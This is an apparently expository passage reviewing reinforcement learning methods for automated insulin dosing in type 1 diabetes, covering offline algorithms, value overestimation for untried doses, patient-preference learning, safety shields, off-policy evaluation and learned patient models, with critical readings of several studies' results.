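The example also shows how little the guarantee covers. A policy that leaves a patient above 300 mg/dL eleven times as often can still satisfy it if the average true reward rises enough, so a bad choice of "true" reward undermines the guarantee. Nobody knows r in advance, because calculating it requires the true reward. The scores in the table come from the penalty strength that worked best for health, which a designer who could observe only the cost could not identify. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report that the occupancy method worked well over a wider range of strengths.

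Both groups trained their policies online in a simulator, where a policy could try millions of doses and exploit gaps in the reward. An offline algorithm has fewer opportunities to do this, because it has less evidence about unusual doses and most such algorithms avoid them. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that this might prevent reward hacking but leave the question to future work. The cause of the problem is still the same in both settings, because if the reward favours low spending, an algorithm with accurate estimates from records will too. Many offline methods stay close to the recorded doses, but that kind of closeness gave no improvement here. The better method is harder to use offline because it requires knowing which states the new policy leads to. Researchers can observe those states by running the policy in a simulator, but can only estimate them from fixed records.

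### Learning what a patient wants

Patients may disagree about how many extra highs are worth accepting to avoid one low. Researchers can try to learn the reward from people's judgements instead of choosing one for everyone.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents an algorithm that corrects a flawed reward function using human feedback. The algorithm trains a policy on the current reward, and a person compares examples of its behaviour with examples from a safe reference policy and judges which are better. The algorithm then learns a correction from these judgements, mostly by lowering the reward for behaviour that the original function overrated, and repeats the process. On a set of reward hacking tests, this took far fewer judgements than learning a reward from scratch. But each round requires running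 a policy that may still be bad, so the method is better suited to a simulator than to a patient.

Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, avoid this by working entirely from past records. In their system, PAINT, a patient draws a line under a graph of their own glucose and insulin, scoring each moment from −1 (disliked) to +1 (wanted more often). A neural network learns to predict these scores and uses them to label the rest of the records. An offline algorithm then adjusts an existing policy, trained on the Magni function, to earn more of the new reward. A penalty keeps the adjusted policy's doses close to the original's, and the patient can set the strength of the preference with a slider.

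Tests of PAINT used three virtual patients, an adult, an adolescent and a child, and formulas produced the labels. No real patient has drawn these lines yet. Each virtual patient had about six months of records from a PID controller, of which about three weeks were labelled.

When the formulas set a target for average glucose, PAINT came within 5 mg/dL of the PID controller's average every time, and had a lower total Magni risk in six of seven comparisons. It also improved on the PID controller when the goal was more time in range, less time below range or steadier glucose. As few as 1,000 labelled readings, about two days' worth, were enough for some improvement.

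The results depended heavily on how a person labels the records. Three labelling formulas all aimed to increase time in range. The one that increased it most, by 6.4 percentage points, rewarded larger doses, but its total Magni risk was about 24,200, higher than the risk of about 20,700 with no target set. A formula that rewarded glucose near 125 mg/dL raised time in range by 3.8 points and had a risk of about 17,600.

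The records limit what a preference can achieve. In one test, the labels rewarded more insulin in the two hours before regular meals. Time in range after meals rose from 33% to 44%, but PAINT gave most of the extra insulin after the meal instead of before it. Emerson and colleagues suggest this happened because the PID controller's doses had varied only half as much before meals as after them, so the records contained little evidence about larger pre-meal doses.

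Another test dealt with "compression lows", false low readings that occur when someone lies on the sensor. The labels rewarded higher doses whenever glucose changed by more than 15 mg/dL in five minutes. PAINT gave about a third more insulin after these events, and glucose became slightly steadier. But this formula can't distinguish a false drop from a real one, when more insulin would be dangerous. A person labelling their own records might remember which lows were false, but the policy would still have to recognise the next one from the sensor data.

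The researchers also reversed some of the labels to imitate serious mistakes. Performance held up even with 80% of them reversed, and fell sharply only when all of them were wrong. They see this as a sign of safety, since bad feedback did little damage. But it also makes it unclear how much of the improvement came from the feedback. A system that behaves almost the same when most of the labels are reversed may be relying more on the existing policy and the records than on what the patient wants.

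PAINT's protection against harmful preferences has two weak points. The existing policy is only as safe as the Magni function used to train it, and the penalty for departing from that policy is based on differences in doses. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy's doses can stay close to the existing policy's while glucose drifts far from where it should be. A patient who fears lows and labels every high reading as good could get slightly too little insulin at every step, and moving the slider towards a stronger preference would increase the shortfall.

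## Offline deep reinforcement learning on thirty virtual patients

PAINT's starting policy came from TD3-BC, an offline algorithm. Emerson and colleagues tested it and two others in 2023 on all thirty virtual patients in simglucose. A neural network sets the basal dose every three minutes, so the policy is far more flexible than a pair of bolus settings. TD3-BC kept glucose in range 65.3% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for a tuned PID controller, without increasing low glucose. The algorithms avoid dangerous doses mainly by staying close to the doses in the records, so the result depends heavily on how good those doses were.

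### What the network controls

The network's eleven inputs, described earlier, are nine glucose readings from the past four hours and estimates of the insulin and carbohydrate still active. They include no information about the time of day, exercise or illness.

The network sets the basal dose for the next three minutes. An ordinary bolus calculator with fixed settings still handles meals, and adds a correction only if the patient has not eaten for three hours. The network can therefore make up for a bad meal dose only by adjusting the basal dose afterwards. The reward is the negative of the Magni risk, with the large penalty for fatal glucose levels described earlier.

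Emerson and colleagues tuned a PID controller to each virtual patient and used it to produce 100,000 readings per patient, or about 208 days of records. To vary the records, they added a 10% error to the carbohydrate counts and noise that pushed the basal dose slightly up or down for a while.

This is a milder version of the random daily settings in Thomas and colleagues' experiment, but it is still artificial. In *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023), Beolet, Adenis and colleagues object that results from data with added noise can't be expected to carry over to real records. They work at Diabeloop, a company that makes closed-loop systems.

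Emerson and colleagues trained a separate policy for each patient three times, from different random starting points, and tested each policy in ten-day simulations. They kept the algorithms' published default settings because tuning them would have meant trying out policies on the patient.

### Why an untried dose can win

All three algorithms build on Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for each dose a in each state s. This is the total future reward if the patient gets that dose now and the policy chooses every later dose, with distant rewards counting for less. After each recorded dose, the algorithm updates its estimate:

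Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The maximum is over all possible doses a′ in the next state.

This rule suits insulin because it carries information backwards in time. If glucose is dangerously low at noon, the update lowers the value of the state at 11:57, a later update lowers the value at 11:54, and so on. Reaching a dose given four hours earlier takes 80 such steps. For PAINT, Emerson and colleagues had to shorten this chain by adding up several recorded rewards before relying on an estimate.

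The weak point is taking the maximum over doses, because the neural network produces a value for every dose, including doses that nobody gave in that state, and the records contain no data to correct those values. The table gives an invented example for a patient whose glucose is steady at 170 mg/dL.

| Dose over three minutes | Times in the records | True value | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
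| 0.05 units | 900 | −210 | −215 |
| 0.5 units | 100 | −170 | −165 |
| 3 units | 0 | −1,000 | −120 |

The usual dose keeps glucose at 170 mg/dL. With a correction factor of 36 mg/dL per unit, an extra half unit lowers it to about 152, which is an improvement, while 3 extra units lower it to about 62, which is hypoglycaemia. The network's estimates for the two recorded doses are nearly right. Its estimate for 3 extra units, which is not in the records, is a guess, and because that guess happens to be the highest of the three estimates, Q-learning selects that dose.

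This is the same selection error that made the best of 27 boxes look too good, but here it also spreads to earlier states, so those that lead towards the bad guess look attractive too. The reward at 170 mg/dL is about −2.1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the state three minutes earlier gets a value of −2.1 + 0.99 × (−120), or about −121. With the best recorded dose, its value would really be about −170. Nearly all of the error of 50 has moved back one step, and up to 22 of it can remain four hours earlier.

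Offline training never tests the 3-unit dose, and more records from the same controller wouldn't correct the guess because they wouldn't contain that dose either.

Distribution shift makes the problem worse once someone uses the policy. Doses that differ from the original controller's lead to different glucose levels, so the patient may reach states that the controller rarely produced. In those states, the network has little data to support its estimates for any dose, including ordinary ones.

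### How the three algorithms limit the guesses

**Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ)** restricts which doses the algorithm can choose. One network learns to generate doses like those recorded in a given state, another adjusts them slightly, and the algorithm picks the dose with the highest estimated value. In the example, BCQ should never generate a dose of 3 units, so it would choose 0.5. BCQ also trains two value networks and relies mainly on the lower of their estimates, which helps when only one estimate is too high.

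BCQ restricts doses by how common they are, regardless of whether they are safe. If the original controller often gave too much insulin after meals, BCQ may do so too. It also picks the dose with the highest estimated value among those it allows, so it can still choose a rare dose whose estimate is high by chance.

**Conservative Q-learning (CQL)** leaves every dose available but changes their estimated values. It lowers the values of doses missing from the records and raises those of recorded doses. If training lowered the estimate for 3 units from −120 to −320, the algorithm would choose the half-unit dose. The aim is an estimate no higher than the true value.

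But CQL lowers the estimated value of untried doses whether they are helpful or harmful. If the correction is too strong, the policy stays with familiar doses even when they leave glucose high.

**TD3-BC** adds a penalty for departing from the recorded doses. (The name combines TD3, an online algorithm, with "behavioural cloning", which means imitating the recorded doses.) The policy maximises the average of:

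λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here π(s) is the dose the policy would give, and a is the dose in the records. The number λ sets how much weight the estimated value gets relative to imitation.

Of the three doses in the table, suppose the recorded one is the usual 0.05 units. Moving to 0.5 units raises the estimated value by 50 and adds a penalty of 0.45², or about 0.2. Moving to 3 units raises it by 95 and adds a penalty of 2.95², or about 8.7. With λ at 0.001, the policy keeps the usual dose. With λ at 0.01, it chooses 0.5 units. With λ at 0.2, it chooses 3 units, because the false gain outweighs the penalty. The method therefore protects the patient only if λ is small enough. Like BCQ, it uses the lower of two value estimates.

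The penalty has another weakness when the records contain two quite different doses for similar states. If a controller gave no insulin half the time and 0.2 units the other half, the dose with the smallest average penalty is 0.1 units, which the controller never gave.

None of the three algorithms sets a separate limit on low glucose, and none tests whether its policy is better than the current treatment.

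### Results by algorithm and age

The table shows average time in range, with time below 70 mg/dL in brackets.

| Method | All 30 patients | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller | 61.6% (0.4%) | 65.8% (0.0%) | 60.6% (0.1%) | 54.2% (1.7%) |
| TD3-BC | 65.3% (0.2%) | 70.0% (0.1%) | 62.0% (0.1%) | 60.1% (0.3%) |
| BCQ | 65.8% (1.0%) | 72.6% (0.1%) | 64.9% (1.6%) | 56.9% (1.2%) |
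| CQL | 56.2% (0.1%) | 62.5% (0.0%) | 56.1% (0.1%) | 44.2% (0.3%) |

TD3-BC's gain of 3.7 percentage points in time in range equals about 53 minutes a day. Children gained most, with 5.9 points more time in range and a large drop in low glucose. They are the hardest group to treat because they are more sensitive to insulin and small dosing errors matter more. Adolescents gained only 1.4 points, or about 20 minutes a day.

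BCQ had the highest time in range overall, but among adolescents it increased time below 70 mg/dL from 0.1% to 1.6%, or from about one minute a day to 23. Although 1.6% is still within the clinical target of less than 4%, the higher time in range does not justify this increase for a patient who had almost no lows before.

CQL caused the least low glucose of the three but still gave worse treatment than the PID controller. Its patients spent about 44% of the time above 180 mg/dL, compared with 38% under PID. CQL is called "conservative" because its value estimates are cautious, which evidently doesn't always lead to healthy glucose.

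Emerson and colleagues also trained an online algorithm, which did far worse. It kept patients in range only 34.9% of the time, and 13.3% of its test runs ended with glucose at a fatal extreme. However, the researchers kept the last version of each online policy, which Fox and colleagues had already found leads to many failures, so the PID controller is the more useful comparison.

The comparison between TD3-BC and the PID controller isn't quite equal, because TD3-BC's inputs include active carbohydrate, which the PID controller ignores. Emerson and colleagues suggest that this early warning of a rise in blood glucose may explain part of the gain. A simpler controller with the same information might have closed some of the gap.

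The published reward totals for all patients are also hard to reconcile with those for the three age groups. Across all patients, the average is about −49,100 for the PID controller and −38,000 for TD3-BC, an improvement of 23%. But each age group has ten patients, so the overall average should equal the mean of the group averages, which is about −39,200 for PID and −36,900 for TD3-BC, an improvement of only 6%. Time in range is less affected, since the group averages give a gain of 3.8 points, almost the same as the headline figure.

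Emerson and colleagues publish only group averages, so readers can't tell how many patients did worse. The adolescents' gain of 1.4 points could mean that all ten improved slightly, or that eight gained 3 points while two lost 5. The published margins of error don't show which happened, because they measure variation between repeated test runs. This is a serious gap for a method meant to personalise treatment. The Seldonian experiments at least included a separate count of harmful changes for each virtual adult.

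### Tests under harder conditions

The researchers then tested TD3-BC against the PID controller in situations that cause trouble in ordinary life.

In one test, the virtual patients overestimated the carbohydrate in their meals by an average of 20% or 40%. The larger error is realistic, since Emerson and colleagues cite a study in which about 82% of participants overestimated the carbohydrate in common foods, by 40% on average. With the 40% error, patients treated by TD3-BC spent 0.6 percentage points less time in hypoglycaemia than those treated by the PID controller. Presumably the policy gave less basal insulin when it detected too much active insulin.

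This can help only to a limited extent. Counting a 60 g meal as 84 g adds 2.4 units at a CR of 10. If a person's basal insulin is 24 units a day, a pump must stop it completely for 2.4 hours to withhold that amount, and glucose may be low well before then. Overestimating meals also increased time in range for both methods, which suggests that the normal meal doses in the simulation were rather small. A patient whose doses were already large enough would tolerate such mistakes less well.

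Irregular meals made little difference to the comparison. Whether mealtimes varied by 0, 30 or 60 minutes, TD3-BC's time in range was at least 3.7 points higher than the PID controller's. With completely regular meals and no snacks, the gain was 6.4 points, but time below range rose by 0.2 points, which is no larger than the margin of error for that increase. Emerson and colleagues suggest that very regular meals may have left too little variety in the training data.

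In the sensor tests, TD3-BC kept an advantage of at least 5.9 points when pressure on the sensor caused false low readings once or twice a day. Missing readings affected it more. Gaps of up to half an hour once or twice a day reduced its time in range by 7.3 points, although it still did better than the PID controller.

The likely cause is that the researchers replaced each missing reading with the target glucose, which the network could not distinguish from a real measurement. If glucose was 60 mg/dL and falling when the signal failed, the policy received a normal reading. An extra input marking missing data might avoid this.

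### Training in an imperfect simulator instead

An earlier study by Fox, as Emerson and colleagues summarise it, was less favourable to offline learning. It compared BCQ and a similar offline method, BEAR, with online algorithms trained in an imperfect simulator of one adult patient. The offline methods produced competent policies, but the online ones did better.

The two studies address different questions, so their findings are compatible. Emerson and colleagues show that an offline policy can improve on the controller that produced its records. Fox asked whether a developer should instead train a policy in a simulator that only roughly matches the patient, since this, like offline training, puts no one at risk. For that one adult, the rough simulator was more useful than the records.

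How far this extends to real patients depends on how accurate the simulator is. Beolet and colleagues argue that online algorithms tend to exploit a simulator's errors. They point to a published policy that kept basal insulin low while glucose stayed above 225 mg/dL after a meal. They reason that glucose in that simulator always falls after meals, so the policy may have learned to wait. In a real person, the same policy could leave glucose high for hours.

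Fox (2020), in *Machine Learning for Physiological Time Series*, the thesis that contains this work, also tested BEAR with help from a simulator. When the methods had only the limited inputs of a real device, this combination outperformed all the baselines with two months of records, but plain BEAR did better with two years. These results suggest that a simulator is most useful when a patient has few records, which is also when offline learning is weakest. However, most of the methods did worse with larger sets of records, which Fox calls curious, so the comparison may not be very stable.

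### Forecasts and dose limits

If a learned policy can't be trusted with unusual doses, a developer can add a separate check before the pump delivers them. Beolet and colleagues limit their policies to 0 to 10 units an hour and leave meal doses to a standard calculator. The system also fits a straight line to recent glucose readings and stops all insulin if the line falls to a low level within the next 15 minutes to an hour.

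The upper limit rules out only extreme mistakes. Ten units delivered over an hour would lower glucose by 360 mg/dL at a correction factor of 36. The straight-line forecast might also miss the danger at first, because glucose can stay high and steady before most of the insulin acts. Stopping the pump then prevents further doses but can't remove the insulin already given.

More recent systems replace the straight line with a learned forecast that depends on the proposed dose. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes a controller called TSODE, which proposes a dose of up to 3 units, forecasts the next 30 minutes of glucose, and widens the safety margin based on its past forecast errors. If the forecast glucose is too low or falls too fast, TSODE reduces the dose to the largest amount that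 passes, or gives none. Fixed rules also limit active insulin and late-night doses.

A thirty-minute forecast is short for this purpose, because only an eighth of a dose has acted by then under the four-hour approximation. A 3-unit dose that eventually lowers glucose by 108 mg/dL would lower it by only about 14 mg/dL in that time. The system also skips the forecast check when glucose is high and rising, which is when a controller is most likely to propose a large dose.

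Liu and colleagues tested TSODE on virtual adults who ate the same four meals every day. TSODE learned by interacting with them for 30 days, so it isn't an offline method. The test covered the next 14 days. The abstract gives a time in range of 87.9%, but the average in the results is 83.75%. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 8.83% of the time, which is more than two hours a day and over twice the clinical limit.

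The system still looks safe compared with its own PID baseline, which left patients with low blood glucose 21.8% of the time. But Emerson and colleagues' PID controller caused almost no lows in virtual adults, so the baseline here was probably badly tuned. In the test on a new patient, adult#005, the PID time in range given for comparison is also wrong, because the 75.1% belongs to adult#001. The PID controller kept adult#005 in range 89.3% of the time, slightly more than TSODE's 88.9%, though with more lows (10.0% against 3.8%).

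The shield that Kwon and colleagues tested forecasts glucose two hours ahead, by which time about half of a dose has acted. It discourages any dose forecast to bring glucose below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 mg/dL above the threshold for hypoglycaemia. They prove that if, for example, the forecast is too high by more than 10 mg/dL at most 5% of the time, a dose that passes this check will keep glucose above 70 mg/dL for those two hours with at least 95% probability.

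Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on one virtual patient per group and tested it on nine others. These policies also learned online. On the new patients, seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 points of time in range, and the shield recovered part of the loss. The gains of 13% to 14% mentioned earlier were in type 2 diabetes. In type 1, the same two algorithms gained 4.7 and 8.1 points, and the average gain across all eight was 4.5. The weakest algorithm's time in range stayed at about 35% with the shield, because the shield mostly chooses among doses that the policy already favours.

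All such checks share a weakness with Q-learning. A forecasting model also learns from recorded doses, so its forecast for an unusual dose may be as much of a guess as the value estimate it is meant to check. Kwon and colleagues' forecasts were off by less than 3 mg/dL on average, but this was on simulated data generated by an existing policy. The forecast and the value estimate may at least be wrong in different ways, and glucose readings over the next two hours will show whether the forecast was right.

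The difficulty is greatest when a learned glucose predictor also serves as the test patient. *GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) trained a predictor for each of 25 real people and then tested policies on those predictors. Once an hour, each policy recommends eating 5 to 50 g of carbohydrate, injecting 2 to 15 units of insulin, or doing nothing. *GUIDE* takes these limits from the recorded doses and meals, and assumes that people follow every recommendation.

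The best method, a combination of CQL and imitation, had an average time in range of 85.5%, and its recommendations resembled the people's own patterns of eating and dosing. But the predictors have the same gaps in their training data as the policies, so a policy could score well for recommending a dose that the predictor wrongly treats as harmless. The dose limits don't prevent this, because fifteen units may be a normal dose for one person before a large meal but could be fatal for another. Limits based on each person's own records would be safer.

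### What staying close to past doses protects

The clearest evidence on this comes from another test, in which Emerson and colleagues trained TD3-BC on records from worse PID controllers. For each patient, they ranked the controller settings they had tried and used the 20th best instead of the best. Compared with these controllers, TD3-BC increased time in range by 3.9 percentage points and reduced time in hypoglycaemia by 4.7 points.

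But compared with TD3-BC trained on the best controller's records, time in range was 13.2 percentage points lower and time below 70 mg/dL was 8.1 points higher. That is almost two extra hours of low glucose a day, even though the algorithm and the amount of data were the same. The policy was better than the treatment it learned from, so a clinic that checked only for improvement would have approved it. It was still unsafe, because time below 70 mg/dL was at least twice the recommended limit.

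Patients whose current treatment works badly could gain the most from a new policy, but learning one from their records is also least safe for them. Keeping the policy close to past doses works best for patients who are already doing well and want a modest improvement.

TD3-BC needed about 100 days of records to do better than the PID controller. With only 21 days, it still produced a policy, but its time in range was poor. A Seldonian algorithm with too little evidence would return No Solution Found and leave the treatment unchanged. None of these three algorithms has an equivalent output, so someone has to decide whether the policy is good enough to use.

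Another limitation is that TD3-BC's penalty compares the network's doses with past doses only in recorded states. If the patient later reaches a glucose level that the old controller never allowed, there is no recorded dose to stay close to, and the network extrapolates.

When a person starts exercising, as in the earlier example, the eleven numbers may look normal even though the body needs less insulin, and the policy will then give its usual dose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Insulin Delivery in Type I Diabetes* proposes adding to dosing policies an estimate of how unfamiliar a state is. This could help with the unusual glucose level but probably not with the exercise.

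Emerson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee what the policy will do in a given situation. They suggest using it as one component of a closed-loop device, with separate safeguards to detect harmful doses and a reliable controller to take over. That use seems reasonable, provided the safeguards don't depend on the same records as the policy.

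## Learning from one person's sensor and pump records

A person's sensor and pump records show only what followed the doses that person received, whereas a simulator lets researchers rerun the same day with a different dose. Researchers who learn a new policy from such records have to estimate how well it would work, usually from the same data. *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Emerson, McConville and Guy, 2023) lists three ways to do this: reweighting the recorded outcomes, estimating the policy's value directly, and testing the policy on a learned model of the patient.

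### Importance sampling over 288 decisions

Importance sampling, the reweighting method, suited the search over 27 boxes because the policy made only one choice a day. A pump that adjusts insulin every five minutes makes 288 choices a day, so the day's weight is the product of 288 ratios, each dividing the probability of a choice under the new policy by its probability under the old one.

If every ratio is 1.1, the weight is 1.1²⁸⁸, or about 8 × 10¹¹. If every ratio is 0.9, the weight is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. A single day with the larger weight would determine the whole estimate.

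Most days would mix the two. Suppose each ratio is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9. A typical day then has a weight of about 0.2, but roughly one day in 70 has a weight above 10, so a few days still dominate. As a rough guide, 75 recorded days give about as much information as four days under the new policy. If the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8 instead, matching a single day under the new policy takes about 80,000 recorded days, or 220 years, compared with four recorded days for the 27 boxes.

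This problem is known as the "curse of horizon", where the horizon is the number of decisions. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains the term with the same product of ratios. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the horizon, even with weighted importance sampling. Another variant weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point, since later doses can't have affected it. But *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this doesn't always make the estimate less noisy.

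Real pump records add two problems. A trained network usually gives one exact dose in each state, and the records almost never contain that dose, so nearly every weight is zero. The recorded doses also come from a person and a device acting together, so nobody knows how likely each one was.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation avoids multiplying ratios. It resembles Q-learning, but it estimates the value of one fixed policy π instead of searching for the best dose:

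Q(s, a) ← r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

A network learns to predict the right-hand side for every recorded step, and the process repeats with the improved network. If Q starts at zero, the first round predicts the next reward, the second predicts the next two, and so on. The final estimate is the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the episodes' starting states. The method needs the recorded states, doses and rewards, but not the probability of each dose. *Insulin4RL* (2026), on insulin in intensive care, uses the method partly for this reason.

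The term Q(s′, π(s′)) adds a new source of error, because π(s′) may be a dose that nobody gave in that state. In the earlier example of a patient at 170 mg/dL, an untried dose of 3 units had a true value of −1,000, but the network estimated it at −120. If the trained policy chooses that dose, fitted Q evaluation has to estimate its value too, and training a second network on the same records adds no evidence about it. The estimate for a dose of 0.5 units is probably sound because it draws on 100 recorded doses. The method is therefore most reliable for policies that stay close to past treatment.

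How researchers prepare the records also affects how accurately they can estimate a policy's performance. In *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) trained policies on data from the UVA/Padova simulator, so they could compare each policy's estimated performance with its real performance. Fitted Q evaluation was fairly accurate when the records kept the original timing of decisions. When the researchers averaged the records into blocks of two or four hours, it predicted 1.5-fold to threefold improvements for policies that only matched the original treatment or did worse.

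According to Frost and colleagues, most recent work on learning treatment policies from clinical data averages records over blocks of time, typically four hours. Averaging turns a short burst of insulin into a gentle rise, and can make insulin given in response to a meal seem to come before it. Fitted Q evaluation can't detect these errors because it uses the same averaged records as the policy.

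*Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning and Off-Policy Evaluation for Personalized Basal Insulin Control* (2023) is the earliest insulin study covered here that applied this method to real records. Zhu, Li and Georgiou trained basal insulin policies with TD3-BC, first for ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents, whose time in range rose while both lows and highs fell. In the simulator, ranking the policies by estimated value gave nearly the same order as ranking them by actual value. They then applied the method to OhioT1DM, a public dataset of sensor and pump records from 12 people with type 1 diabetes, and the estimated value rose for all 12.

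Testing the evaluation method where the true values are known was sensible, but a method can rank policies correctly and still get their values wrong. Suppose three policies have true values of −300, −250 and −200, and the method estimates −200, −150 and −100. The ranking is correct, but if current treatment scores −180 in the records, the second and third policies look like improvements when all three are worse.

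The simulator test also can't show how well the method works when factors missing from a real person's records, such as illness or an unlogged snack, affect their glucose. Zhu and colleagues give a result for each person, but each is an estimate from a value network fitted to records from the same group. A patient also can't tell from a rise in estimated value how much time they would spend below 70 mg/dL. Fitted Q evaluation could estimate this time separately, using a reward that counts only low readings.

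*Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) also relies on estimated values. Its data come from 25 older people with type 1 diabetes, and its actions include meals and physical activity as well as insulin. To shorten the chain of decisions, the algorithm treats the night as a single choice at 22:00. It reached higher estimated values than a standard algorithm, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the standard one fell short. But a higher estimate can come from a better policy or from a larger overestimate, and there was no test on patients to show which it was. The researchers also repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the data. This shows how much the result depends on which records are in the sample, but it can't show the effects of untried doses, because they are missing from every resample.

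### Models of a patient learned from records

The third approach is to build a model that predicts glucose from past readings, insulin and food, then use it to simulate how glucose would respond to the policy's doses. The simulation produces complete glucose curves, so researchers can report time in range and check for low glucose. The risk is that a model can forecast accurately without learning how insulin affects glucose.

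Suppose a pump gives 1 unit an hour when glucose is steady at 120 mg/dL, and 2 units an hour when glucose is at 180 and rising. An hour after the higher dose, glucose is usually 200, so in these records more insulin comes before higher glucose. A model that learns this pattern will forecast well while the pump settings stay the same, but it may mispredict the effect of a new policy that doubles the dose at 120.

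Emerson and colleagues studied a combined 19 years of records from 18 people who used home-built closed-loop systems. A neural network predicted glucose more accurately than the Hovorka model, a widely used set of physiological equations, but it mixed up the effects of insulin and carbohydrate. People usually take insulin when they eat, so the two effects are hard to separate in the data, and unlogged meals make this harder. The network was also less accurate in situations where safety matters most.

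A model can also fail by barely responding to insulin. In *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild* (2020), a neural network trained on real records gave similar forecasts whether or not the person had just taken 8 units of insulin. At 36 mg/dL per unit, that dose would eventually lower glucose by 288 mg/dL. A dosing policy tested on such a model could give an overdose with no visible effect on the predicted glucose.

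Physiological equations prevent the crudest mistakes because insulin always lowers glucose in them, but they can still get the size of the effect wrong. In the same paper, a physiological simulator with fixed parameters forecast that glucose would fall to zero within three to four hours, even with basal insulin alone. A hybrid model, in which a neural network adjusts the equations' parameters over time, responded in the right direction to both insulin and food.

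### An artificial pancreas fitted to six people

Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, used a hybrid model to test policies for six people from OhioT1DM. They chose people whose records include heart rate, which they used to estimate how hard each person was exercising. They used the first seven of the eight available weeks and took hourly averages of the data.

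The patient model has six equations, for glucose, insulin in the blood, the delayed action of insulin, and three effects of exercise. A neural network learns a glucose curve that fits both the sensor readings and the equations, and estimates the equations' parameters at the same time. These include how fast insulin clears from the blood and how strongly exercise draws on glucose. The parameters can change over time, from 0.2 to 1.8 times a reference value. Body weight was missing from the records, so the researchers assumed 60 kg for everyone.

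The fitted model followed the recorded glucose closely for five of the six people. This is weak evidence that it would respond correctly to different doses, because its parameters could be adjusted so freely to match the recorded data. Deng and colleagues didn't use the eighth week, which the dataset's creators had set aside for testing.

Suppose a person at 200 mg/dL takes 3 units of insulin, which lower glucose by 108, and eats an unlogged snack that raises it by 72. Glucose ends at 164. Because the snack is missing from the records, the model may estimate that insulin lowered glucose by only 12 mg/dL per unit that evening, instead of 36. If a new policy gives 6 units at the same moment, the model predicts 128 mg/dL, close to ideal, but glucose would actually fall to 56.

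The policies came from BCQ and TD3-BC, two of the algorithms that Emerson and colleagues had tested on virtual patients. A network takes the last five hourly glucose values as input and sets a single insulin rate for meals and background needs. The patient doesn't have to announce food or exercise, which would be convenient. But one aim of the work was to prevent lows caused by exercise, and the policy doesn't use heart rate, although the patient model does, so the policy can react to exercise only after glucose starts to fall, and then only once an hour.

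The reward is also poorly suited to preventing severe lows. Between 80 and 180 mg/dL, the penalty grows with the distance from 120, up to a maximum of 0.25. Outside that range, it is always 10. An hour at 40 mg/dL therefore gets the same penalty as an hour at 181.

Most of the six people often had high glucose, so the researchers let the policies use up to twice the highest recorded insulin rate, with a cap of 5.4 units an hour. This weakens the main protection that offline learning offers, because the records don't show what happens at rates above the recorded maximum. If each unit lowers glucose by 36 mg/dL, an hour at the cap would eventually lower it by 194 mg/dL.

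The researchers trained each policy for 10,000 episodes, kept the version with the highest reward, and tested it on the fitted model of the same person. The test repeated the recorded meals and exercise and changed only the insulin. Both algorithms increased the time glucose stayed between 80 and 180 mg/dL in all six people, with TD3-BC slightly ahead. Both also scored significantly higher rewards than the people's own treatment. The policies gave more insulin to people with frequent highs and less to patient 591, the only person who'd had a spell of low glucose.

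These results show that the method can find doses that work better in a model of each person's past, but not that the doses would have worked better in the person. The model and the policy learned from the same records, so if an unlogged snack makes extra insulin look safe, the policy may give too much and still score well in the test. Deng and colleagues found that larger networks gave better glucose results for two of the patients, and adjusting the design to the test in this way makes a good score easier to get.

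The evidence on lows is especially limited because only patient 591 had significant ones. The researchers acknowledge that their results therefore apply more to treating high glucose than to preventing low glucose. Hourly averages can also hide lows. For example, 20 minutes at 55 mg/dL and 40 minutes at 100 mg/dL average to 85 mg/dL, which counts as in range. Frost and colleagues' warning about averaged records may apply here, although they tested longer blocks.

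The study shows each person's glucose and insulin curves, which makes it easier to see who might benefit, but it doesn't compare the learned policies with a simpler controller. In most patients, the policies gave insulin roughly in proportion to glucose, so a basic proportional rule might have done nearly as well.

### GUIDE

Khamesian and colleagues designed GUIDE to advise the person, not to control the pump. Its hourly recommendations include the five-minute slot in which to act. It uses records from 25 adults who already had automated pumps, with an average of about 44 days of data per person.

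The researchers divided each person's records by date. They used the first 80%, about 36 days, to train a personal glucose predictor called GLIMMER. They took 100 starting points for training the policies from roughly the next seven days, and ten for testing from the last two days or so. From each starting point, the predictor forecasts an hour of glucose, the policy acts, and the forecast becomes part of the input for the next hour. Twenty-four steps make a simulated day. The simulation adds three main meals at random times, averaging about 65 g of carbohydrate each.

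Even the offline algorithms learned from this simulation. The researchers used the predictor to generate simulated data and trained the policies on that rather than on the doses people had taken. "Offline" here means that the simulated data stayed fixed. A penalty for unusual doses therefore keeps the policy close to the simulated doses, which may differ from any the person has safely taken.

The comparison covered five methods: CQL-BC and TD3-BC, which combine value estimates with imitation; offline and online versions of SAC, which encourages varied actions; and online PPO, which limits how much the policy changes at each update.

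| Method | Time in range | Below 70 mg/dL | Variation in glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL-BC | 85.5% | 0.5% | 15.2% |
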